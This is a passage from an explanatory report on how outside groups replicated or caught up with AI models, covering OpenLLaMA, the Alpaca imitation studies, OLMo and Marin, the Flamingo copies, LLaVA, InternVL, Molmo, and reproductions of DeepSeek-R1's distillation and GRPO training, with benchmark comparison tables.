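OpenLLaMA 3B, which has no counterpart among Meta's models, averaged 53, and the second version of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56. Geng and Liu left out two tests on which their models did suspiciously well, in case the questions had leaked into the training data.

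Both copies score within 1 percent of the originals on average and use the same architecture, so they meet the criterion Cottier set for copies of GPT-3, and more clearly than OPT-175B did. The averages make the match look slightly closer than it is, because they include four tests on which all the models score close to chance. On most of the other tests, the copies score a few points lower than the originals.

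OpenLLaMA's success makes the data a less likely cause of RedPajama-INCITE's shortfall. On HellaSwag, with scores adjusted for length, RedPajama's model was almost 6 points behind LLaMA-7B. OpenLLaMA 7B, which was trained on the same text as RedPajama's model, was 1 point behind. The old chips and the low learning rate probably did more harm than wrong guesses about filtering.

The lag was short partly because the models were small. Training LLaMA-7B takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, an eighth of GPT-3's total. At OpenLLaMA's speed of 2,200 tokens per second on each chip, 1,000 chips would finish the training in a little over five days. Neither project released a copy of the 33- or 65-billion-parameter model. The larger one would have taken about 14 times as much computation as LLaMA-7B.

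### Alpaca and imitation

Other groups skipped pretraining. In March 2023 a group at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. Alpaca followed instructions far better than LLaMA. Similar models followed, including Vicuna, whose developers claimed it had 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Alpaca is a case of distillation rather than a replication of either model, since it contains LLaMA's weights and its makers didn't know the design of OpenAI's model. In 2023 it was unclear how much of the original model's ability distillation transferred.

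Geng and Liu also tested this with Gudibande, Wallace and other colleagues. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), they fine-tuned GPT-2, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 percent of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal or better.

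Tests with known answers gave different results. The researchers also used ChatGPT to write about 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions test, and trained separate models on them. ChatGPT scored 31 percent on Natural Questions.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

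The broad mix made both models worse, while the narrow set cut the 11-point gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT by 7 points. The broad mix also did not improve general knowledge or programming, and adding more of it hardly helped. Using a larger base model helped much more.

The imitation models did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also did so 13 percent of the time and the imitation model 81 percent, about the same rate as a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily mistake a fluent, confident answer for a correct one. The imitation models also produced less toxic text, so they had picked up some of ChatGPT's caution.

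Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge a model already gained in pretraining. Their experiments support this for small amounts of ordinary conversation, about a thousandth the size of LLaMA's pretraining data, but are weaker evidence for other kinds of model output. Developers later gained much more by distilling worked reasoning, notably from DeepSeek-R1.

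### Fully open models

A few developers release everything that Meta kept back. Ai2 does this with its OLMo models, whose training data drew partly on RedPajama. Marin, which started at Stanford and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena, also publishes its experiments and mistakes while training is going on.

By 2025 such models were close in performance to open-weight models whose developers disclose less. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that Marin's 8-billion-parameter model, released in May 2025, beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 benchmarks. Meta had released Llama 3.1 8B ten months earlier, alongside the larger model that caught up with GPT-4 after 16 months.

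Marin later compared its 32-billion-parameter model with four others, all before instruction tuning. The third column below excludes the three mathematics and programming tests.

| Model | Average of 19 tests | Average of the other 16 | MATH | Data and code public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B | 65.2 | 69.5 | 15.3 | Yes |
| OLMo 2 32B | 63.2 | 68.0 | 12.7 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 65.1 | 69.5 | 25.8 | No |
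| Qwen 2.5 32B (Alibaba) | 68.1 | 70.0 | 36.3 | No |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 (Nvidia) | 68.6 | 68.2 | 68.3 | In part |

Mathematics and code account for most of Marin's shortfall against Qwen and all of its shortfall against Nemotron. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* says OLMo 2 performs similarly to Qwen 2.5 32B at a third of the training cost. In Marin's figures, OLMo 2 scores 5 points lower than Qwen, or 2 points lower without the three mathematics and code tests, though Ai2's comparison included instruction-tuned models.

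The fully open projects are further behind in the later stages of training. In October 2026 Marin released Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters, of which about 2 billion are active at a time. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) puts it level with OpenAI's gpt-oss and nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Very little good data for reinforcement learning is public. Feuer reports that other young laboratories buy theirs from brokers, but a project that promises to publish all its data can't do that.

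Pretraining seems to have improved. Ai2 released Olmicro, its newest family of small models, on 30 November 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest model has 2.7 billion parameters and averages 56.5 on Ai2's own tests. SmolLM3 3B averages 56.7 but was trained on more than twice as much text.

Marin's newest model is much larger, with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. By the 6ND rule, training it took about eight times as much computation as training GPT-3. A charitable foundation provided the chips, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Open Athena expected pretraining to end on 1 December, but Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that it finished on 5 November.

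Before such runs, the team publishes a forecast of the result. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the final loss of an earlier run, with 129 billion parameters, was within 1 percent of the forecast. A forecast this accurate is evidence that the written recipe includes most of what determines the loss, at least when the same team follows it.

### What other groups do with a complete release

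Marin shows how a second group uses a complete release. It took the dimensions of its 32-billion-parameter model from OLMo 2 32B, and it acknowledges that its 8-billion-parameter model followed OLMo 2's practice of adding better text near the end of training. But 97 percent of the 32-billion-parameter model's early training text came from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset. Held (2026) reports in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that the data for the 535-billion-parameter model came from 152 open datasets, most of it from a handful of laboratories. Marin's team therefore did not have to reconstruct anyone's filters from a paragraph of description, as RedPajama's team had to.

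Marin's training run became unstable even though its developers had OLMo's recipe and the remedy was already public, as it had been with BLOOM's initial weights. Ai2's team had reported that QK-norm, an extra normalization step inside attention, protects large models against loss spikes. Marin's developers knew this but left it out because their smaller model and a trial at 70 billion parameters had been stable without it. They later called this hubris. After 80,000 steps the loss spikes became unmanageable, and neither a different optimizer nor a rebuilt optimizer state helped for long. Marin's developers then added QK-norm to the half-trained model. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes stopped.

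Reusing another group's data can also introduce faults. A set of mathematics problems from Dolmino, an Ai2 dataset, included test questions from GSM8K. Marin's developers trained their model on these problems in Ai2's format, and it then scored about 22 points below the weakest rival when the questions came in the usual format. The developers found the cause, returned to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the last stage with other data, which raised the score from 55 to 69 percent.

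At least one company has retrained an OLMo model from the released materials, though not exactly. In 2024 the chip maker AMD used OLMo's code and design, and 1.3 trillion tokens of Ai2's data, to train a model with 1 billion parameters on its own chips. AMD reported average scores close to those of Ai2's model of the same size, which was trained on more than twice as much text. A model page on Hugging Face describes a similar attempt to copy the second OpenLLaMA recipe on 128 H100 chips. The page lists the copy's scores but includes no comparison under the same conditions. It also lists a learning rate of 3 × 10^-5, a tenth of the one Meta used for LLaMA-7B.

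An exact retraining would mainly be a check, since anyone who wants the model can download it. Researchers who want to know how a model learns can use its intermediate checkpoints. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), for example, compares ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens, with recordings of human brain activity. Repeating the training up to the last of these would take about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than half of what GPT-3 needed.

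## Flamingo and GPT-4V: open vision-language models

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and answers in text. In April 2022, DeepMind described Flamingo in enough detail for others to rebuild it, but did not release the weights, code or data. Outsiders took 16 months to replicate it at full size. OpenAI released GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in September 2023 and disclosed almost nothing about how it was built. A year later, an open model had matched GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model.

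### How Flamingo works

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) built Flamingo by adding layers to connect two models that DeepMind had already trained, an image encoder and the language model Chinchilla. They froze the weights of both models and trained only the new layers. In the largest Flamingo, about 10 billion of the 80 billion parameters were new.

The image encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors, one for each region. DeepMind had trained it to match pictures with their captions. A video produces many grids, so the amount of data varies between inputs.

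The second part, the resampler, has 64 learned queries, each of which uses attention to gather information from the whole grid. It outputs 64 tokens however large the input is, which reduces the computation needed in the next step.

The third part feeds those tokens to the language model through new cross-attention layers inserted between the existing ones. In these layers, each piece of text draws on the 64 tokens of the image just before it. A gate controls how much gets through:

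new signal = old signal + tanh(α) × output of the new layer.

Each layer learns its own α, which starts at 0. Since tanh(0) is 0, the model at first behaves exactly like Chinchilla, and the images gradually influence its output as training proceeds. Without the gate, a small Flamingo's overall score fell from 70.7 to 66.5 and training became less stable.

Flamingo learned mostly from web pages that mix text and pictures, which taught it to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. When DeepMind left these pages out of training, the small model's score fell to 53.4. DeepMind trained the largest model for 15 days on 1,536 Google TPU chips.

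Alayrac and colleagues published Flamingo's layer sizes, learning rate and dataset weighting, along with pseudocode for its new parts. On a conference checklist, they answered no to the question of whether they had released what others need to reproduce the results, because the code and data were proprietary.

### OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS

Two groups followed Flamingo's design closely and replaced the parts DeepMind had not released. LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, announced the first OpenFlamingo in March 2023. It was built on Meta's LLaMA 7B (Willison, *Announcing Open Flamingo*). *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) described five later versions that August. The same month, Hugging Face released IDEFICS, the only copy at Flamingo's full size.

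| Part | Flamingo | OpenFlamingo (August 2023) | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Chinchilla, up to 70 billion parameters | MPT or RedPajama, up to 7 billion | LLaMA, up to 65 billion |
| Image encoder | DeepMind's own | OpenAI's CLIP | An open version of CLIP |
| Web pages with images | 43 million | 101 million (Multimodal C4) | 141 million (OBELICS), plus Wikipedia |
| Captioned images | 2.1 billion | Part of LAION-2B | About 1.2 billion |
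| Captioned videos | 27 million | None | None |

DeepMind's experiments indicated roughly how much performance a copy might lose by using some substitutes. Replacing DeepMind's captioned images with an earlier LAION dataset lowered the small model's score by 4.3 points, and replacing its image encoder with CLIP lowered it by 5.8. If the two losses add up, a copy with both substitutes would keep 60.6 of 70.7 points, or 86 percent. The smallest OpenFlamingo averaged 85 percent of the matching Flamingo's performance. The agreement is partly luck, since OpenFlamingo also used a different language model and different web pages.

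The web pages were the hardest part to replace. *OBELICS* (2023), Hugging Face's paper on its dataset, describes filtering spam, menus, logos and duplicates out of 41.2 billion Common Crawl documents. Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed the team, reports that this pipeline took two months of a project that ran from March to August.

The next table compares the models when the prompt includes 32 worked examples. The caption scores measure similarity to captions that people wrote, and can exceed 100. On HatefulMemes, guessing scores 50. The last row averages each model's seven scores as a percentage of Flamingo's.

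| Test | Flamingo-9B | OpenFlamingo-9B | IDEFICS-9B | Flamingo-80B | IDEFICS-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (captions) | 106.3 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 113.8 | 116.6 |
| Flickr30K (captions) | 72.8 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
| VQAv2 (questions about photos) | 60.4 | 53.3 | 57.9 | 67.6 | 65.9 |
| OK-VQA (questions needing outside knowledge) | 51.0 | 42.4 | 49.6 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| TextVQA (reading text in photos) | 32.6 | 23.8 | 28.3 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
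| VizWiz (questions from blind users) | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| HatefulMemes | 63.5 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 70.0 | 52.5 |
| Share of Flamingo's score | 100 | 87 | 91 | 100 | 97 |

IDEFICS-80B therefore just misses the 2 percent tolerance that Cottier used for copies of GPT-3. HatefulMemes accounts for the whole shortfall. The copies do little better than guessing on that test, so even "75 percent of Flamingo's score" overstates how well IDEFICS-80B did. The COCO result also overstates its performance, because Hugging Face's *IDEFICS*, the page that accompanies the weights, says that the training data included COCO. Without those two tests, the copy and the original are level on average.

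OpenFlamingo learned less than Flamingo from examples in the prompt. With no examples, OpenFlamingo-9B scored 52.7 on VQAv2, slightly above Flamingo-9B. With 32, Flamingo-9B gained 8.6 points and OpenFlamingo-9B only 0.6. OpenFlamingo's developers suspected the web pages in their training data, most of which had few images. But IDEFICS-9B gained 7.0 points after training on OBELICS, where the typical page has only one image. The placement of images within the pages is a likelier cause. Multimodal C4, which OpenFlamingo used, matches images to sentences by estimated similarity, while OBELICS, like DeepMind's dataset, keeps them where they were on the page. LLaMA, the language model in IDEFICS, may also have been better at using examples than OpenFlamingo's MPT.

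OpenFlamingo's design adds two special tokens, one to mark an image and one to mark the end of the text that goes with it. In the 4-billion-parameter versions, a fault in the software that split the model across chips forced the team to leave both tokens at their random starting values. In a smaller test, doing this lowered accuracy on VQAv2 from 17.6 to 5.5 percent when the prompt had no examples.

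### What went wrong in training IDEFICS

Hugging Face published its notes on this project, as it had for BLOOM. The *M4 Training Experiments Logbook and Knowledge Memos* is a public collection of logs and records of what the team did after incidents, kept mainly for the team's own use. Team member Victor Sanh summarized the problems in a lecture on "the things we don't write in papers".

According to *Training an open-access 80 billion parameters vision and language model* (Sanh, 2023), early runs all failed in the same way, with the loss falling, then falling very slowly for a while, then shooting up and staying high. This happened in bfloat16 but not in float16, the reverse of what the BLOOM team had found. Neither cleaner data nor a different image encoder helped, and a larger language model made the loss diverge sooner. The team also tried lower learning rates, heavier penalties on large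 weights and extra normalization in other places, with little lasting benefit.

The cause was in attention, which scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. These scores had become so large that each token attended almost entirely to one other token. The IDEFICS team fixed this by normalizing the queries and keys before multiplying them, a step called QK-norm. If both vectors have length 1, for example, their product must lie between −1 and 1. Marin's developers later left this step out of their 32-billion-parameter model and had to add it halfway through training. The Flamingo paper did not include QK-norm, which the IDEFICS team took from a February 2023 paper on very large image encoders.

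Normalization didn't prevent every spike. Sanh counted 11 returns to an earlier checkpoint in 35,000 steps of the 80-billion-parameter run, some followed by a lower learning rate. *OBELICS* reports three restarts for the same model, perhaps because it counts only the spikes from which the model could not recover. *OBELICS* also gives a running time of about 14 days on 512 A100s, while the page with the weights gives 28 days. The second figure is probably right, since Hugging Face also lists 672 hours and uses them to calculate carbon emissions.

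The final run lasted 28 days and took about 344,000 A100-hours. Preliminary experiments had already used 300,000 A100-hours and 385,000 hours on older V100s. If a V100 counts as two fifths of an A100, the ratio of their peak speeds, the experiments took about 1.3 times as much computing as the final run. The team needed this computing even though it had a complete description of the design. Sanh's first conclusion was that people don't appreciate how hard such systems are to train.

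### GPT-4V and the LLaVA shortcut

In March 2023, OpenAI showed that GPT-4 could interpret images, but Analytics India Magazine reported that the feature was still in a limited test when IDEFICS came out in August. OpenAI released it more widely on 25 September, with a safety document that contained "virtually no information about the engineering process", according to Nomic, a company that worked with Hugging Face on mapping the IDEFICS data.

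By then, a simpler way to get similar behaviour already existed. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), published that April by researchers in Wisconsin, at Microsoft and at Columbia, introduced LLaVA. *LLaRA* (2024), a robotics paper that builds on LLaVA, explains that a small adapter converts the image encoder's output into vectors the language model can read, and that training then adjusts both the adapter and the language model. The image in effect becomes a run of extra words in the prompt. LLaVA has no resampler or gated layers.

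LLaVA's developers needed examples of people asking about pictures and getting good answers. GPT-4 could write such conversations, but the version they could use accepted only text. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes how they instead gave GPT-4 each picture's captions and the coordinates of boxes around the objects in it, which people had already supplied for an existing dataset. From a caption about a beach and boxes marked "dog" and "person", GPT-4 could write a plausible conversation about the photograph without receiving it. It produced 158,000 samples, consisting of conversations, detailed descriptions and questions that require reasoning.

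LLaVA scored 85.1 percent as high as text-only GPT-4 on a synthetic set of such tasks; GPT-4V was not yet available for comparison. The test was made the same way as the training data, which favours LLaVA. As with the text models that imitated ChatGPT, fluent conversation could hide gaps in knowledge. GPT-4 had also written the training data from captions and boxes, which leave out most of what is in a picture. When GPT-4V arrived, another group used it to write training data from the images themselves, and published the result within two months as *To See is to Believe* (2023).

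Hugging Face later also fine-tuned a conversational version of IDEFICS, its faithful copy of Flamingo, on seven datasets, including LLaVA's. It noted that ChatGPT or GPT-4 had played some part in making each of them.

### InternVL and Molmo

*How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) presented InternVL 1.5, with public weights and code, in April 2024, seven months after GPT-4V's release. The team came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, the company SenseTime and several Chinese universities. They used a much larger image encoder than LLaVA's and split large images into tiles so that small print stayed legible. InternVL 1.5 had the best result of any model, open or closed, on 8 of 18 benchmarks.

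Later versions of InternVL stayed close to OpenAI's newest models. *InternVL3.5* (2025) describes models of 1 to 241 billion parameters, with an added stage of reinforcement learning. The models came out in August 2025, the same month as GPT-5, and the paper reports slightly better results than GPT-5 on general tasks with images and text. That claim covers one group of tests and comes from InternVL's developers.

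Ai2 wanted an open model that did not learn from a closed one. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024), published in September, describes the result, Molmo. Ai2 had people describe images aloud in detail, instead of getting captions from GPT-4V as other developers did. It also collected questions and answers about images, and a set in which people pointed at objects. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that the 72-billion-parameter Molmo matched GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet across 11 benchmarks and 325,231 comparisons in which people chose between two models' answers. OpenAI had released GPT-4o four months before Molmo.

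Molmo is good evidence that a proprietary teacher model was convenient but not necessary. The survey's claim that Ai2 built it "entirely from scratch" is too strong, because the largest version started from Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and OpenAI's CLIP, whose weights are public but whose training data is not.

### Whether the Flamingo paper shortened the delay

| Original | Open model | Time between them | How close |
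|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo (paper, April 2022) | IDEFICS-80B | 16 months | 97 percent of its scores |
| GPT-4V (release, September 2023) | InternVL 1.5 | 7 months | Ahead of all models on some tests |
| GPT-4o (release, May 2024) | Molmo 72B | 4 months | About level |
| GPT-5 (release, August 2025) | InternVL3.5 | Under a month | Slightly ahead on general tasks |

Flamingo, the model with a detailed paper, took the longest to match. The comparison is loose because the first row measures a replication lag and the others measure capability lags, but it provides no evidence that a detailed paper helped outside groups catch up sooner.

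Much of the delay in copying Flamingo was probably due to the lack of a strong enough language model that outside groups could use. Flamingo needed something like Chinchilla, and Meta published LLaMA only in February 2023, ten months after the Flamingo paper. The first OpenFlamingo followed in about a month and IDEFICS-80B in six. A weaker copy was possible earlier because OPT had been available since May 2022. Sanh's team compared older language models in this role and ranked OPT first, ahead of GPT-Neo, GPT-2 and BLOOM. It is unclear why nobody released a large copy built on OPT. The chips and the image data would have been obstacles with any language model.

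OpenFlamingo provides the cleanest measurement of what the language model contributes. Gao, Awadalla and their colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter version twice with the same design and image data, once on a plain RedPajama model and once on the same model after text-only training to follow written instructions. With 32 examples, the second version scored 47.3 on VQAv2 and 34.7 on OK-VQA, compared with 43.0 and 26.4 for the first.

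Increasing the model size from 9 to 80 billion parameters, with the same image encoder, raised the VQAv2 score by 7.2 points for Flamingo and 8.0 for IDEFICS, although the connecting layers also grew. *What matters when building vision-language models?*, a later Hugging Face study, concluded that at a fixed size, a better language model improves the result more than a better image encoder.

Better language models can't fully explain the later progress. The second IDEFICS, with 8 billion parameters, scored 70.4 on TextVQA, while the fine-tuned 80-billion-parameter original scored 39.3, according to a table in Hugging Face's *idefics2-8b-chatty*. The newer model had a far smaller language model, so most of that gain must have come from better methods and data. Higher resolution is one likely reason, since the first IDEFICS shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, too few to read most signs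 or labels.

Those methods were mostly public, which complicates the contrast between Flamingo and GPT-4V. OpenAI published nothing useful for replicating GPT-4V, but LLaVA's paper, code and data had been out for five months when GPT-4V was released, and anyone could generate more data with OpenAI's paid models. Outsiders could not query Flamingo, so groups replicating it could not use it to generate data.

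The Flamingo paper saved groups replicating the model from searching for a design, because DeepMind had already tested the alternatives. Most of them lowered the score by 2 to 11 points. Replacing the resampler with a simple adapter lowered it by 4.1 points, and letting the language model's weights change lowered it by 8.0. LLaVA later made both changes and still worked well, probably because it was trained on a small set of conversations instead of a huge collection of web pages.

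## DeepSeek-R1: reproducing the reasoning training

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a report on the method. Outside groups soon matched the smaller models that DeepSeek had made with the same methods, but nobody seems to have repeated R1's full training at its original size.

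### From o1 to R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 is hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
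| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (practical programming) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but was well behind it on factual knowledge. It came out about four months after o1-preview and five weeks after the o1 version in the table, and both intervals are capability lags.

DeepSeek's researchers described R1's training algorithm, part of its method, in February 2024, before o1 appeared. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, an early update on an attempt to copy R1, reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said DeepSeek had discovered ideas similar to those behind o1. R1 therefore looks partly like an independent discovery, although o1 had already shown that the general approach worked.

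Some people suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote that its web data contained many answers from those models but that it had not added any deliberately. DeepSeek also applied its reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 was available. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The method can therefore work without text from o1, but the experiment doesn't show how much R1 itself benefited from OpenAI's outputs.

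### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, its already pretrained mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. It first made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base, with no worked examples to imitate. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training.

The rewards came from simple rules. A program gave a point if the final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer, or if code passed its tests. Another rule rewarded the model for putting its working between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model in training tends to exploit that network's mistakes.

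The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question. If answer i gets the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model answers a question 16 times, as in DeepSeek's training, and gets 4 right. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has more influence. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

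GRPO maximizes the average, over the answers in each group, of

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D_i.

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. D_i measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The older standard method, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how well a partial answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation.

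R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek therefore made R1 in four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. It used the same samples to distil R1 into six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. DeepSeek also reported that searching through a tree of partial answers and scoring each step of the reasoning had both failed, which gave other groups a reason not to start with those approaches.

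DeepSeek did not release the training code or data. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of replications, reports that DeepSeek also left out the settings for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A reader in January 2025 therefore had the formula for GRPO but not the value of ε or the learning rate.

Outside groups tried to copy different parts of this work, with very different results.

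| Target | Copy | Time after R1 | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model | OpenR1-Distill-7B | 4 months | Level on three tests, 4.5 points lower on the fourth |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | DAPO | 8 weeks | 50 against 47 on AIME 2024 |
| R1 at its original size | Apparently none | – | – |

### Copies of the distilled models

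The distilled models were the easiest to replicate because anyone could download R1 and use it to generate new training data. Hugging Face started its project, Open R1, about a week after R1's release. Generating the data took substantial computing power. R1 fits on 16 H100 chips, but Hugging Face needed 32 to generate answers efficiently, and the answers averaged about 6,000 tokens.

Hugging Face's project page, *Open R1* (2025), divides the work into three steps: reproducing the distilled models, reproducing R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and taking a base model through every training stage to a finished model. Hugging Face completed the first step on 26 May 2025 by releasing 350,000 checked solutions from R1 and a model trained on them. The next table gives both models' scores in Hugging Face's own tests.

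| Test | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's distilled 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The copy would meet Cottier's 2 percent standard on average, since the two averages are within half a percent of each other, but would miss it on MATH-500. That shortfall is probably real, because it is larger than chance would usually produce on 500 problems.

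Other groups had matched DeepSeek's larger distilled model by then. The table shows results that Zhang and colleagues collected for models with 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | 79,000 | 73.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 |

Light-R1 needed only a tenth as many examples as DeepSeek because it chose them carefully and kept to mathematics. It collected a million problems, dropped those that a small model could often solve, and kept R1's correct solutions to the rest. Hugging Face also got better results from a subset of 94,000 problems than from the whole of an earlier set of 220,000, perhaps because the other problems were easier.

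Groups also had to check the solutions carefully, because a rule-based checker could reject most of the good ones. For another dataset, Bespoke-Stratos, such a checker accepted only 25 percent of R1's solutions to mathematics problems, while a small OpenAI model used as the judge accepted 73 percent.

These results are much better than those Gudibande and colleagues got in 2023 by fine-tuning LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as much text as the 2023 experiments used. But LIMO did well with 817 examples, which suggests that models learn more from worked reasoning than from ordinary conversation. The base models had also improved greatly since LLaMA.

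Distillation also beat reinforcement learning at this size. When DeepSeek applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B, the model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, more than 25 points below the distilled model of the same size. A group that only wanted a good small model had little reason to attempt the harder training. A distilled model could even beat R1 on a narrow task. Hugging Face reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions to programming problems outscored R1 on problems from an international olympiad.

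### Reinforcement learning from a base model

The cheapest attempts at R1-Zero's method reproduced one of the model's behaviours rather than its scores. DeepSeek had reported an "aha moment", in which R1-Zero stopped partway through a solution to recheck its earlier steps. Within two weeks of R1's release, TinyZero had produced similar behaviour in a 3-billion-parameter model for less than $30. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported that reasoning had emerged in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

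Such demonstrations are weak evidence that the method works well on hard problems. In DeepSeek's own early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive.

DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2.5-32B gave outsiders a much better test. The starting weights and the final score of 47 were public, so any group could train the same model from the published description and compare its score with DeepSeek's.

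A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong did this in March 2025. Their paper, *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025), reports that plain GRPO reached only 30. They suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out critical details, and wrote that other researchers had also struggled to reproduce its results. The work they cited included Open-Reasoner-Zero, another open project that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models.

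Yu and colleagues then added five techniques, one after another.

| System | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| With overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| With a higher clip limit | 38 | 2 |
| With a soft penalty for length | 41 | 3 |
| With token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| With dynamic sampling (the full DAPO system) | 50 | 8 |
| DeepSeek's result | 47 | – |

A training program has to cut off overly long answers and by default treats them as failures, which penalizes sound reasoning just for its length. Yu and colleagues used overlong filtering, which excludes these answers from the update. This also made training more stable.

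The team raised the upper clip limit from the usual ε of 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. With an upper limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise to only 1.2 percent. The limit for a token at 90 percent is 108 percent, which it can never reach. Common tokens therefore become more likely while rare ones stay rare, and the model's 16 answers end up nearly identical.

A soft length penalty applied to answers longer than 16,384 tokens. It grew steadily to a full point at 20,480 tokens, so an answer of 18,432 tokens, for example, lost half a point.

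DAPO uses a token-level loss, which gives every token the same weight. The version of GRPO that Yu and colleagues started from averages the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so each token in a 100-token answer counts a hundred times as much as one in a 10,000-token answer. With this averaging, training penalizes repetition in long answers too lightly, and the model learns less than it should from good long answers. Yu and colleagues valued the change more for stability than for the one-point gain.

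When the model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, they all get an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. Such questions become more common as the model improves, so less of each batch is useful. The team used dynamic sampling, which meant generating answers until they had a full batch of questions with mixed results. Each step required more generation, but training took fewer steps, so the total training time hardly changed.

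The 17-point gap between plain GRPO and DeepSeek's result is the clearest measure of how much the description left out, but it depends on the team's defaults. Another team might have scored above or below 30 with plain GRPO. The gains from individual techniques also depend on the order in which the team added them. Dynamic sampling might have added less than 8 points if it had come first.

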